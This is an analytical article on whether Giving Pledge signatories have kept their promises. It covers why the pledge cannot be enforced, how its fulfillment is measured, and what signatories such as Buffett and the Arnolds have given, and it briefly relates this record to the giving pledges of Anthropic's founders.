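# Have Billionaires Kept Their Giving Pledges? The Record and What It Predicts for AI Developers' Promises

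## The Giving Pledge and why it cannot be enforced

The Giving Pledge is a public promise by very rich people to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started it in 2010 with 40 American signatories. By 2025 there were 256, including 194 from the United States, according to *The Giving Pledge at 15* from the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that favors higher taxes on wealth. New signatures have become rarer, and some signatories have withdrawn. The institute counts a couple or family that signed together as one signatory, so a divorce can raise the number. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted two couples who signed jointly and later split, after which the former wives joined separately.

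The idea grew out of a private dinner for billionaires in New York in May 2009. Nobody there talked about a pledge, according to *The $600 billion challenge* (Loomis, 2010), the *Fortune* article that made the campaign public. Carol Loomis was a friend of Buffett's and edited his letters to shareholders. The founders tried out the idea at later dinners, and guests responded well. Half the wealth of the 400 richest Americans would have come to about $600 billion, and tax data suggested that the very rich were giving far less than half. Loomis estimated that the 400 highest-income taxpayers gave at most 11% of their income in 2007. Among estates that filed tax returns in 2008, four-fifths left nothing to charity. The founders would have liked to ask for more than 50% but doubted they could get it. Gates called 50% a "low bar" that would encourage people to join.

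### What signatories promise

Anyone with at least $1 billion may sign the Giving Pledge, and so may anyone who would have that much if they had not given it away. According to the pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026), signatories commit "the majority of their wealth" to charity, either while they are alive or by will. The organization publishes their names, along with a letter if they choose to write one.

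That sentence gives no date for valuing the signer's wealth, so it can be read in two ways. Suppose someone signs with $2 billion and gives away $1 billion over the next decade, while the rest grows to $5 billion. This person has given half of the fortune they had at signing, but a sixth of the $6 billion they have had to give in total.

The Giving Pledge also sets no deadline before death. Signatories give "at their own pace" and can fulfill the pledge through a bequest. Nonprofit Quarterly pointed out that the pledge has no interim benchmarks, which makes it easy to put off giving and leaves signatories decades in which to change their minds.

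Signatories also choose the recipients. The Giving Pledge's *Frequently asked questions* page rules out political donations but accepts gifts to a signatory's own foundation. Signatories don't have to report anything, and the page says the Giving Pledge is "not an oversight organization". The Gates Foundation, which hosts the pledge, had never formally evaluated it when *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* looked into its effects. The *Chronicle* said the criticism it heard most often was the lack of accountability.

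Signatories can choose to specify details that the Giving Pledge does not ask for. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised more than 99% of his wealth, said he would give away about 4% of his remaining shares each year, and set a deadline of ten years after the settlement of his estate for spending the proceeds. He also ruled out endowments.

The Giving Pledge also does not ask for a legal commitment. In a 2010 statement quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bill Gates, Warren Buffett ask billionaires to pledge*, Gates and Buffett said, "The pledge is a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract." The organization's *Frequently Asked Questions* still included the phrase "a moral commitment – not a legally binding one" in September 2025, but the organization had dropped it by May 2026. The deletion probably matters little, since most of the obstacles to a lawsuit would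 exist without the disclaimer.

### When US courts enforce a promise to a charity

A promise to make a gift is not normally legally binding, but Drennan (2015), in *Charitable Pledges*, found that American courts almost always enforce a pledge to a particular charity, while English courts generally refuse to. Many donors do not know whether their pledges are binding, and about 95% of the standard pledge forms in Drennan's sample did not make this clear.

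Courts can enforce a pledge on two main grounds. One is consideration, meaning something the donor asked for and received in exchange for the promise. It need not be worth much. In California, a charity's promise to name a building or a scholarship after the donor is enough (Park 2015, *Enforceability of Charitable Pledges*).

The best-known case on consideration is *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown* (Cardozo, 1927). In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston signed a form promising the college $5,000, due thirty days after her death. The money was for a fund in her name to educate students for the ministry. She paid $1,000 in 1923 and repudiated the rest in 1924. After her death the college sued her executor for the balance.

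Benjamin Cardozo, chief judge of New York's highest court, ruled for the college. He reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to keep Johnston's name attached to the fund. Because she had asked for that, the duty was consideration, and the two sides had a contract. Two of the seven judges dissented. Judge Kellogg saw no reason to "strain ourselves to make it, not a gift, but a trade", and the form seems to support him. But American courts are typically willing to stretch contract law to enforce charitable pledges, as the majority did here.

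The other way to enforce a pledge is to show that the charity relied on it. If a charity hires builders because a donor has promised to pay for a new wing, a court may hold the donor to the promise even though the donor got nothing in return. Lawyers call this promissory estoppel. Courts have stretched this doctrine too, with some inferring reliance merely because a charity had kept operating.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, tried to simplify the law on this point in its Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Section 90(2) makes a pledge to a charity (a "charitable subscription") binding "without proof that the promise induced action or forbearance." But a Restatement has force only where courts adopt it. Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, found that only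 New Jersey and Iowa seemed to have adopted this rule without qualification. Even under section 90(2), a court must find that enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice.

Even a charity with a good claim may prefer not to press it. In 2016 Duke University filed a claim against the estate of the donor Aubrey McClendon for the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge, then withdrew the claim.

### Why nobody can sue a signatory

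Johnston's form specified a college, a sum, a due date and something to be done in return. The Giving Pledge specifies none of these, and each omission blocks a lawsuit in a different way.

A court must find a promise before it can enforce a pledge, and Abely notes that "a mere statement of intent" is not enough. Signatories use the word "promise", but the founders said from the beginning that they were not making contracts, and courts generally accept such statements.

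Even if a judge overlooked this, the promise would still have to be made to someone in particular. Johnston made hers to Allegheny College, whereas a signatory makes a promise to the public. Any charity might receive the money one day, so no particular charity can show that the signatory owes it anything, and none has standing, the legal right to bring the case.

No charity has given signatories anything in return for their pledges, either. The Giving Pledge organization comes closest, since it publishes signatories' names and runs gatherings for them. A lawyer could try to argue that this counts as consideration, because Cardozo's opinion cites an old rule that even a tiny service suffices. But the organization does not collect donations, so it would be suing over money that nobody promised to it.

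A charity also cannot enforce the pledge by arguing reliance, because a sensible charity would not start building in expectation of a gift that could go to any cause. Section 90(2) would excuse a charity from proving that it relied on a pledge, but it does not make a charity the recipient of a pledge that doesn't name it.

A court would also have to decide what "half" means without a valuation date, and when the signatory broke the promise. Signatories cannot break it while they are alive, because a will can still fulfill it. After death, the executor follows the will, and if the will leaves everything to the children, a charity has no claim of its own.

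Other signatories might be able to sue to enforce a pledge, because some American courts have treated the promises of several donors as consideration for one another. A Florida court in 1973 counted about eleven states that had accepted this theory. The risk may help explain why the founders called the pledge moral. In Holland & Knight's *Pledge Aside, Dead Billionaires Don't Have to Give Away Half Their Fortune* (2015), the estate lawyer David Scott Sloan says that this wording stops signatories from suing fellow billionaires who fail to give. The theory would fit the Giving Pledge poorly anyway, because signatories each pick their own causes. It suits donors who jointly fund a single project, such as a college, that none of them could pay for alone.

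State attorneys general oversee charitable assets, but a fortune that its owner has only promised to give away is still private property. Drennan notes that an attorney general will not sue a donor to enforce a pledge, but might sue a charity's board for failing to collect it. Under the Giving Pledge, there is no charity board to sue.

Billionaires can still make binding promises, and Sloan pointed out that they routinely sign enforceable pledges to individual charities. Geis (2014), in *Gift Promises and the Edge of Contract Law*, argued that a donor could make any gift promise binding through a contract with a willing third party, giving the recipient rights that the donor cannot revoke. The founders wanted many signatures and chose a form that is easy to sign.

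### Where a signatory can put the money

Signatories of the Giving Pledge can withdraw or change their pledges without legal consequence. A completed gift is irrevocable, but the donor may keep a good deal of influence over the money. Years may also pass before any of it reaches a working charity, meaning one that spends money on services, research or aid. The delay depends on the vehicle that receives the gift.

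| Vehicle | Is the gift final? | Who controls the money? | Required yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift to a working charity | Yes | The charity, within any conditions attached to the gift | None |
| Private foundation | Yes | Its board, often the donor or family | About 5% of assets |
| Donor-advised fund (DAF) | Yes | The sponsoring charity in law; the donor advises | None |
| Limited liability company (LLC) | No | The donor, as owner | None |
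| Bequest | Only at death | The donor until death, then the executor and the recipient | None before death; afterwards it depends on the recipient |

A private foundation is a charity that one donor or family usually funds and controls. The tax code, excerpted in Missouri Southern State University's *Code Sections*, sets a foundation's minimum annual distribution at 5% of a base that consists roughly of its investments. The IRS's *Tax on private foundation failure to distribute income* lists adjustments to this minimum, the main one being a subtraction for certain taxes the foundation pays. A foundation with $10 billion in investments must distribute roughly $500 million a year. It can keep growing indefinitely if its investments earn more than it pays out.

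Foundations that break this rule face large penalties. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that falls $100 million short owes a tax of $30 million for each year or part of a year that the shortfall lasts, and another $100 million if it fails to make up the difference within 90 days of a notice from the agency. A foundation that pays out more than the minimum can count the surplus toward its minimums for the next five years.

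A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a public charity. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately, and the IRS says that the sponsoring organization then has legal control of the money. The donor can still advise on grants and investments, and sponsors usually follow that advice, so the donor has more control in practice than in law. No rule requires an individual account to pay out anything in a given year.

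An LLC is an ordinary company that the donor owns, so moving shares into one is not a gift, even if the donor announces it as one. The owner can invest the money for profit, spend it on politics or take it back, and it becomes a donation only when the company gives it to a charity. A bequest is almost as easy to reverse while the donor is alive, because a mentally competent person can rewrite a will at any time.

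A signatory could fulfill the Giving Pledge immediately by moving half their fortune into a donor-advised fund (DAF), even if no working charity had yet received any of the money.

The seven founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, have left themselves similar freedom. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts the total at about $79 billion at the latest private share price. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic called these pledges voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients still uncertain. Gifts to foundations and donor-advised funds (DAFs) would both count. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has also made promises about sharing the wealth that AI creates. Giving Pledge signatories have had more than fifteen years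 to keep a similar promise. Their record is some of the best evidence available on how much of the promised money AI developers and their founders will irrevocably give away if they become as rich as investors expect, and how much of that working charities will get to spend.

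## How fulfillment is measured

The Giving Pledge does not check whether signatories keep their promises, so the estimates come from outsiders. The most detailed are from the Institute for Policy Studies (IPS), which calculates a fulfillment ratio for each signatory:

G / (G + W)

IPS calculates G / (G + W), where G is everything the signatory has given to charity and W is the signatory's current wealth. A signatory fulfills the pledge if this ratio is at least one half. The denominator includes the gifts because signatories would be richer by at least that amount if they had kept the money. For signatories who have died, IPS uses their wealth at death and counts bequests as gifts.

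John Arnold, a former energy trader, and Laura Arnold, a lawyer, had given about $4.76 billion by 2025 and had $2.93 billion left. They had therefore given away 62% of the combined total, or 4.76 / (4.76 + 2.93). IPS found that no other living American who signed in 2010 and was still a billionaire had given away more than half.

A gift reduces a signatory's remaining wealth (W) and increases the total they have given (G) by the same amount, so W + G doesn't change. A signatory who has given less than half of that sum can reach half by giving another (W − G) / 2. For example, someone who has given $2 billion and has $10 billion left needs to give another $4 billion.

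### Money given and money paid out

The Arnolds gave most of their money to their own foundation. IPS counts such gifts in full when the foundation receives them, which fits the Giving Pledge's rules.

*Forbes* magazine is stricter. Since 2020, its philanthropy scores for the 400 richest Americans have counted only money that reaches working charities, which includes a foundation's grants but not the donor's contributions to the foundation. The formula is otherwise the same, dividing giving by the sum of giving and current wealth, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Forbes’ Adjusted Rankings Reveal Swelling Fortunes, Meager Rates of Giving*. Billionaires below 1% get a score of 1, and those above 20% get a 5, so someone can get the top score after giving far less than half. After the change, the number of billionaires with the lowest score rose from 72 to 127.

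The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a donor with $100 million puts $60 million into a foundation, which has so far granted $10 million to working charities. IPS would calculate 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. *Forbes* would calculate 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. *Forbes* leaves out the $50 million still in the foundation because it no longer belongs to the donor and no working charity has received it.

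This probably explains most of the disagreement over the Arnolds. *Forbes* credited them with 44% in February 2026, according to the newsletter Build with Bracket. If they still had $2.93 billion, working charities had received about $2.3 billion, roughly half of what IPS counts. The Arnolds, the only living couple to pass the IPS test, therefore fall short on the *Forbes* test. The gap is also large for George Soros, an investor who never signed the Giving Pledge. Lake (2026), in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*, reported that Soros had committed $32 billion to philanthropy and that *Forbes* estimated in 2024 that he had distributed $21 billion of it.

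Commentators disagree about which gifts should count. Inside Philanthropy's *Do the Forbes Philanthropy Scores Give Foundation Donors Too Much Credit?* (2022) called *Forbes* "absolutely right" to exclude contributions to foundations and donor-advised funds (DAFs). Philanthropy Roundtable's *How We Value Charitable Contributions Matters* objected that leaving out DAFs and unpaid pledges made the scores "less meaningful". The IPS rule is better for judging whether someone has kept the Giving Pledge, since signatories never promised to bypass foundations. The *Forbes* rule is better for measuring how much money charities have been able to spend.

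Counting a foundation's grants instead of the donor's gifts to it can make the donor look more generous. The venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Ann put $34 million into their foundation between 2001 and 2016, much of it in shares of companies such as Amazon and Google. According to IPS, the shares rose enough for the foundation to make about $583 million in grants. IPS credits the couple with giving the foundation 0.3% of their wealth. Counting the grants instead would raise that to between 4% and 5%.

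### Early gifts and growing fortunes

The Doerrs' case points to the main weakness of the fulfillment ratio. IPS counts gifts at their value on the day the donor made them, while the donor's remaining wealth keeps growing.

A donor who has 100 and gives away 60 has a ratio of 60%. If the remaining 40 then grows tenfold, to 400, the ratio falls to 60 / 460, or 13%, and the donor has to give another 170 to reach half. A second donor who starts with 100, waits until it has grown to 1,000, and then gives away 600 has a ratio of 60%. Both gave away 60% of what they had at the time, but the ratio of the one who waited is more than four times as high.

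The words "at least" in IPS's reasoning cover a lot here. Without the gift, the first donor would have 1,000 rather than 460.

Someone can give steadily forever and never reach a fulfillment ratio of one half. If a fortune earns r percent a year and its owner gives away a smaller g percent of it every year, total giving eventually approaches g / (r − g) times the remaining fortune, and the fulfillment ratio approaches g / r. An owner who gives 4% a year while the fortune earns 12% will approach a ratio of one third. If the whole fortune is in one company's stock and all the growth comes from the share price, this owner would still eventually give away nearly all of the original shares.

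A group's giving can also rise in dollars while falling as a share of its wealth. *Forbes* found that the lifetime giving of the 400 richest Americans was $32 billion higher in 2025 than a year earlier but had fallen from 5% of their wealth to 4.6%, according to an article republished by Graphic Online. Over the next year their fortunes grew another 21%, and a *Forbes* headline reproduced in *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire* (Mark, 2026) put their giving at 4% of their wealth.

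The ratio of giving to the sum of giving and remaining wealth makes donors look more generous when their fortunes shrink. The oilman T. Boone Pickens gave away about $1 billion and died with $500 million, a ratio of 67%. He had been worth $4 billion at his peak in 2007, and part of the drop came from investment losses.

### Warren Buffett's shares

Buffett is the best real case for comparing the measures, because nearly all his wealth is in one stock, Berkshire Hathaway, and he has published how many shares he owns. In a June 2025 Berkshire Hathaway statement, he said he had owned 474,998 Class A shares when he began his annual gifts in 2006 and had neither bought nor sold any since. Those shares were worth about $43 billion in 2006, more than 98% of his net worth.

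After his latest gift, in November 2026, Warren Buffett had 182,140 Class A shares and 1,162 Class B shares (Lake, 2026, *Warren Buffett is giving $5.4 billion to his family foundations for Thanksgiving*). Since 1,500 Class B shares equal one Class A share, his Class B shares add up to less than one Class A share. He still has 38% of his 2006 holding, so he has given away 62%.

*Forbes* credits him with about half as much. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World's Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) reproduced its figures of $68.3 billion given and $146 billion left. It also gave the share donated as 31.87%, which is 68.3 / (68.3 + 146).

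The difference comes almost entirely from the share price. A Class A share was worth about $90,000 in 2006 and about $890,000 in November 2026, a rise of roughly 12% a year. Buffett's gifts were worth a little over $70 billion on the days he made them. The same shares would be worth about $260 billion now, and he still has about $160 billion. With gifts valued at today's price, the fulfillment ratio is 62%, the same as when it is calculated by counting shares.

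Buffett measures his giving in shares. In his 2010 pledge letter, he reported that he and his late wife had distributed about 20% of theirs. Counting shares is the fairest way to measure what he has given up, since he would have about $420 billion if he had kept them all. But charities never had the $260 billion that the donated shares would be worth today. Most of his gifts went to the Gates Foundation, on the condition that it pay out each one by the following year, in addition to its legal minimum. The money was therefore spent early and missed the later growth. It is hard to judge how much that early spending was worth compared with a larger gift today, and none of these measures captures it.

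Few other signatories could measure their giving by share count, because the method works only for someone who holds a single asset for decades without trading it and who discloses the holding.

Buffett has changed his plans for the rest. He announced in 2024 that the Gates Foundation would receive nothing after his death, and in July 2026 he left it out of his annual gifts for the first time since 2006. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in June that he was waiting for an outside review of the foundation's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He instead gave 12 million Class B shares to four family foundations, and another 9,225,000 in November.

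Buffett said in a Berkshire Hathaway statement that all his remaining shares will go to those four foundations by December 31, 2034, "one way or the other". Pollard (2026), in *Warren Buffett says kindness 'compounds' as he gifts about $5.5 billion*, described the November gift as an acceleration of his giving. He gave away the equivalent of 14,150 Class A shares in the two 2026 rounds, and would need to average about 22,500 a year to finish on time. The new deadline is for donating the shares, whereas his 2010 letter set a date for spending the money.

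### Giving compared with wealth at signing

A third way to measure fulfillment is to divide total giving by the donor's wealth when they made the promise. By June 2025, Buffett's gifts since 2006 had been worth about $60 billion when the foundations received them, or 140% of the $43 billion he had when he made his promise. On the same date, his fulfillment ratio was 60 / (60 + 145), or 29%, and his share count was 58%.

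MacKenzie Scott had $38 billion after her 2019 divorce from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and she signed the Giving Pledge two months later. She has since given away more than $26 billion, about 70% of her wealth at signing. *Forbes*, which measures giving as a share of giving plus remaining wealth, put her at 46% in February 2026. By June her remaining wealth had reached nearly $37 billion, mostly because Amazon shares rose (Fortune, 2026). That would lower her ratio to about 42%, even though she had given no less.

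If the pledge is measured against wealth at signing, signatories know from the first day how much they owe, and they can't fall behind because the stock market rose. But people who sign early and then become much richer can meet this standard by giving away very little of what they have. IPS estimates that the wealth of Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and his wife Priscilla Chan has grown by more than 4,000% since they signed in 2010. They could give half of their 2010 fortune with a little over 1% of what they have now. "The majority of their wealth" is hard to read as wealth at signing, especially since the Giving Pledge allows people to fulfill it by will, when their wealth would normally mean whatever they leave.

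The fulfillment ratio is probably the best general test, provided the reader knows how far rising prices can lower it. A low ratio can mean that someone gave a lot early or gave very little.

### Where the numbers come from

Private foundations file annual tax returns that list their major donors and grants. These returns are the best data on signatories' giving, but they usually go back only about 25 years. For older foundations, the Institute for Policy Studies adds the assets shown on the earliest available return. That figure includes investment gains and leaves out any grants the foundation had already made.

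For gifts outside foundations, the Institute for Policy Studies relies on press releases, news reports, a commercial database called Wealth-X, and lists compiled by *Forbes* and the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*. The *Chronicle* counts gifts to foundations and donor-advised funds but leaves out what those vehicles later pay to charities, to avoid counting the same money twice. Wealth figures come from the *Forbes* list of billionaires as of April 21, 2025.

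These sources leave gaps, most of which make the fulfillment ratio too low:

| Gap in the data | Likely effect on the fulfillment ratio |
|---|---|
| DAF accounts, which do not have to name their donors | Too low |
| Anonymous gifts | Too low |
| Gifts through an LLC that its owner does not announce | Too low |
| Foundation returns that lag behind wealth figures | Usually too low |
| Unpaid pledges that researchers count as gifts | Too high |
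| Assets in family trusts that wealth estimates miss | Too high |
| Errors in estimates of private companies' value | Either way |
| Wills | None now, but final giving may be much higher |

Many gifts to donor-advised funds (DAFs) may be missing from the public record. The Institute for Policy Studies found $5 billion in publicly reported DAF gifts from the 2010 signatories and called this "undoubtedly an undercount". If *Forbes* doesn't learn of a gift, it can distort the ratio of giving to wealth twice, because the money is left out of the donor's giving and still counted as the donor's wealth.

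The delay in foundation returns matters too. When IPS published its report in July 2025, most returns were available only through 2023, so it compared wealth from 2025 with giving that was often two years out of date. Even the choice of day can make a difference. IPS's figures for Buffett, $55 billion given and $162 billion left, work out to 25%, compared with 29% from his own figures two months later. (IPS describes the $55 billion as "roughly a third of his wealth", but that leaves the gifts out of the denominator.)

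IPS tries to count actual gifts rather than pledges, but its totals include some pledges. It credits the fashion designer Diane von Furstenberg and her husband, the media executive Barry Diller, with about $160 million in direct giving, of which $130 million was a pledge to a New York park.

Hidden giving matters more when a signatory is close to half. Ken Langone, a co-founder of Home Depot, and his wife Elaine prefer to give anonymously and have no private foundation. Their public gifts come to $371 million and their wealth to $8.9 billion, a ratio of 4%. To reach half, they would need to have given another $8.5 billion in secret, which seems very unlikely. For someone at 40%, a few unreported gifts could be enough to reach half.

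Donations that leave no public record make it especially hard to verify claims that people have given almost nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that about a quarter of signatories had less than $1 million in known donations over the previous ten years, but some of them may have given generously in private.

The ratio also leaves out wills. Buffett has said that his will leaves about 99.5% of his estate to philanthropy, and other signatories may have similar wills that nobody outside the family has seen. IPS is right not to count these plans, because they can be revoked, but without them the ratio can only measure a living signatory's progress.

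### Replies to the IPS figures

IPS wants higher taxes on wealth, so it has a political stake in its findings. It called the Giving Pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable, and not our ticket to a fairer, better future". Pledgers whose fortunes grow quickly score lower on its measure, which helps its case. However, IPS publishes its data and formula, and *Forbes*, which doesn't campaign for such taxes, uses the same fraction with a stricter definition of giving.

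A Giving Pledge spokesperson told CNBC that the IPS report was "misleading" because it excluded gifts to foundations, as Lake recounts. IPS in fact includes those gifts, which make up about 80% of the giving it attributes to the 2010 signatories. The objection applies much better to the *Forbes* score. In a statement to The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), a spokeswoman did not dispute the numbers. She said that the pledge had "helped create new norms of generosity" and that each signatory brings their own approach.

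The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies philanthropy, was a likely critic of the IPS report. Its article *A report on the Giving Pledge* called IPS "left-of-center" but repeated the report's main findings without challenging the method. This is weak support for the findings because the article did not check the figures.

Chuck Collins, who co-wrote the report, was less harsh than the report when he spoke to the *Chronicle*. He said that signatories' wealth was growing faster than they gave it away, and that this was "not the fault of the billionaires". That is fair to someone like Buffett, who gave at a steady rate while his stock soared. But it doesn't make the pledge "unfulfillable", because any signatory with a low ratio could raise it to one half with a single large gift to a foundation, and most would still be billionaires afterwards.

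## What living signatories have given

Most living signatories of the Giving Pledge have given away far less than half their wealth. In July 2025, the Institute for Policy Studies (IPS) made the fullest count, which covered the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010. IPS chose them because journalists and researchers had had fifteen years to learn about their giving. Fourteen of the 57 had died, with no surviving spouse who had also signed. The other 43 included 32 who were still billionaires and 11 whose wealth had dropped below $1 billion.

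Those 32 had a combined $908 billion, 283% more than in 2010, or 166% more after inflation. Twenty-nine of them were richer than when they signed, even after their gifts. Fifteen had more than tripled their fortunes, and five had increased theirs more than sixfold.

IPS estimated that the 2010 signatories had given about $206 billion to charity over their lifetimes. The 32 who were still billionaires would have had to give another $367 billion to give away half their wealth. For comparison, all individuals in the United States gave $392 billion in 2024. IPS also warned that gifts on this scale could cost the US Treasury $272 billion in lost taxes. That is 74% of the $367 billion, the highest rate of tax saving IPS cites, so the real cost would probably be lower.

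IPS did not calculate an overall ratio for people who signed after 2010. The United States had 110 signatories who were still billionaires, with a combined $1.7 trillion. The 32 who signed in 2010 held a little over half of that, and Elon Musk, who signed in 2012, held another $364 billion.

### The group's overall ratio

IPS put the average share given by the 32 at 17.8%. As a check, its other totals imply a fulfillment ratio of about 16% for the group as a whole. A signatory who has given G and has W left must give another (W − G) / 2 to reach half. The Arnolds are already past half, so the $367 billion is what the other 31 need to give, and their wealth exceeds their gifts by twice that, or $734 billion. They have about $905 billion, so they must have given about $171 billion. With the Arnolds' $4.76 billion, all 32 have given about $176 billion and have about $908 billion left, and 176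 / (176 + 908) is about 16%.

A ratio of 17.8% for the whole group would mean gifts of $197 billion, leaving only $9 billion of the $206 billion for the other 25 signatories. That looks too low, because IPS credits more than $7 billion to three of those who have died (Paul Allen, Barron Hilton and T. Boone Pickens). The 17.8% may instead be an average of individual ratios. Either way, the group has given roughly 16 to 18%, about a third of what the pledge asks for.

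The signatories' gifts are a much larger share of what they had when they signed. If $908 billion is 283% more than they had in 2010, they started with about $237 billion, and their $176 billion in gifts equals 74% of that. This percentage is also a calculation, and it somewhat overstates what they have given since signing, because IPS counts lifetime giving, including gifts made before the pledge existed, such as Ted Turner's $1 billion gift in 1998. The 2010 figure is approximate too, because IPS assumed that five signatories missing from that year's *Forbes* list had $1 billion each.

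Growth in their wealth therefore accounts for most of the shortfall. If the 32 had made the same gifts but ended up with the $237 billion they started with, their ratio would be 43%, and they would need to give another $30 billion rather than $367 billion. This comparison is rough, because rising share prices also paid for many of the gifts. It also doesn't show that the signatories were unable to give more. After their gifts, they were $671 billion richer than in 2010, a gain almost four times what they had given.

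### Four fortunes dominate the totals

Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates had given $58 billion by IPS's count, and Warren Buffett had given $55 billion. Together, the three gave 55% of the 2010 signatories' total and about 64% of the estimated $176 billion from the 32, though they held only a third of the group's wealth. Without them, the group's ratio falls from 16–18% to 9–12%.

Mark Zuckerberg, Priscilla Chan and Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle, lower the ratio. Together they had about $335 billion, 37% of the group's wealth, and had given less than $11 billion. They account for $162 billion of the $367 billion shortfall.

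These four fortunes make up about 70% of the group's wealth, so averages are a poor guide to the typical signatory. Without them, IPS's average of $28 billion per family falls to about $10 billion. The ratio for everyone else is between 16 and 21%. This is close to the whole group's ratio only because the large gifts from Gates, French Gates and Buffett roughly offset the small ones from Zuckerberg, Chan and Ellison.

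IPS published profiles of some signatories. The last two columns below are calculations from its figures for giving and wealth in 2025.

| 2010 signatory | Given ($ billion) | Wealth left ($ billion) | Fulfillment ratio | Further gift needed to reach half ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laura and John Arnold | 4.76 | 2.93 | 62% | None |
| George Lucas and Mellody Hobson | 3.6 | 4.7 | 43% | 0.55 |
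| Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates | 58 | 136 | 30% | 39 |
| Ted Turner | 1.1 | 2.8 | 28% | 0.85 |
| Warren Buffett | 55 | 162 | 25% | 53.5 |
| Carl Icahn | 0.35 | 4 | 8% | 1.8 |
| Steve and Jean Case | 0.14 | 2.3 | 6% | 1.1 |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | 9.8 | 173 | 5% | 82 |
| Michael and Lori Milken | 0.37 | 7 | 5% | 3.3 |
| Larry Ellison | 1.05 | 162 | 0.6% | 80 |

IPS picked these people because their stories were notable, so they are not a representative sample. Some would also dispute IPS's figures. Steve Case, who founded America Online, and his wife Jean told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2019 that they had given more than $300 million, over twice what IPS found six years later. Using that figure would roughly double their ratio, to about 12%.

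### Earlier counts and later news

IPS's 2023 report followed a different group, 73 living signatories who were already billionaires in 2010, whatever year they signed. According to The Daily Beast's *The Problem With the Billionaire Promise to Give It All Away*, their wealth had more than doubled by the end of 2022, and 30 of them had more than tripled theirs. The 2025 report found almost a fourfold increase, but it covered different people, so comparing the two reports does not show how much faster fortunes grew after 2022. Zuckerberg and Chan appear in both, and their fortune was up by more than 1,000% in the first and more than 4,000% in the second.

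The two reports also give some idea of how uncertain the estimates are. IPS credited Turner with at least $1.3 billion in direct gifts to charity in its 2023 report, but with at least $1.1 billion in 2025. Lifetime giving can't go down, so IPS must have changed what it counted or corrected a mistake.

The 2025 count seems to be the latest. IPS's September report, *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), focused on how much foundations and donor-advised funds (DAFs) pay out. Fortune (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July.

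Buffett died on December 1, 2026. Removing him from IPS's 2025 totals lowers the ratio for the remaining living billionaires to between 14 and 16%.

### Have only the Arnolds reached half?

IPS says that the Arnolds are the only living 2010 signatories who have fulfilled the pledge, but its calculation covers only the 32 who are still billionaires and leaves out the 11 who are not. Giving away a lot of money is one of the main ways to stop being a billionaire, so the calculation tends to miss the most generous signatories.

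IPS itself lists seven signatories who dropped below $1 billion largely because of their giving:

- David Green
- Lyda Hill
- Irwin and Joan Jacobs
- Marguerite and Gerry Lenfest
- Billi and Bernie Marcus
- Bernard Osher
- Joan and Sanford Weill, whom IPS describes as a likely case

Anyone with less than $1 billion left who has given away at least $1 billion has a ratio above one half. Some of the seven have probably done this. David Green and his wife Barbara founded the craft store chain Hobby Lobby, and IPS says that they gave ownership of the company to an undisclosed charity in 2022. Their fortune had reached $13.7 billion at its peak, so a gift of the whole company would put them far past half. (IPS dates the peak to 2024, two years after the gift, so something in its account is wrong.)

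The Marcuses are another probable case. A 2023 IPS press release, carried by Common Dreams, listed them among the signatories whose fortunes had grown fastest, with a 714% increase. Everyone in that comparison had at least $1 billion in 2010, so the Marcuses must have reached at least $8 billion. Two years later, IPS reported that they had fallen below $1 billion, mainly because of their giving. If so, they gave away several billion dollars. But Bernie Marcus, another co-founder of Home Depot, died in 2024, and his fortune may have left the *Forbes* list because of his death.

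The seven may not all have reached half. IPS notes that many of them were barely billionaires to start with. Someone who had $1.1 billion and gave away $200 million would have dropped off the list with a ratio of only 18%. At least one of the 43 living signatories from 2010 has reached half, and probably more have, perhaps as many as eight. The number could be higher still, because IPS did not publish ratios for the four who lost their billionaire status mainly through falling asset values or leaving their companies.

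The claim also doesn't extend to people who signed later. *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025) ran under a headline saying that only 9 of the 256 signatories had followed through. That figure adds the Arnolds to eight signatories who had died, and compares the total with everyone who ever signed, although IPS had tested only 54 of them (32 living and 22 dead). Lutz also wrote that most of the 11 former billionaires had not lost that status through giving, but IPS found that seven of them had.

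At least one foreign signatory, Azim Premji, may well have given away half his wealth. Premji, who founded the Indian technology company Wipro, had donated $21 billion by 2019, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That is at least half unless he still has more than $21 billion.

MacKenzie Scott, who signed in 2019, came close to giving half. IPS's 2025 figures were $19 billion given and $24 billion left, so she had given 44% of the total and needed to give another $2.5 billion to get there. Lake (2026) reported in *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts* that she gave $7 billion in 2025. That would have taken her to about 60% if Amazon's share price had stayed flat, but it rose, which kept her at about 42%.

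In 2019 the *Chronicle* estimated the Arnolds' wealth at $3.3 billion and their gifts to their foundation at about $1.5 billion, or 31% of the two combined. By 2025 they had given more than three times as much and had slightly less wealth left than in 2019. They gave generously, but their fortune also grew slowly enough for their giving to keep up.

### The arithmetic of growth

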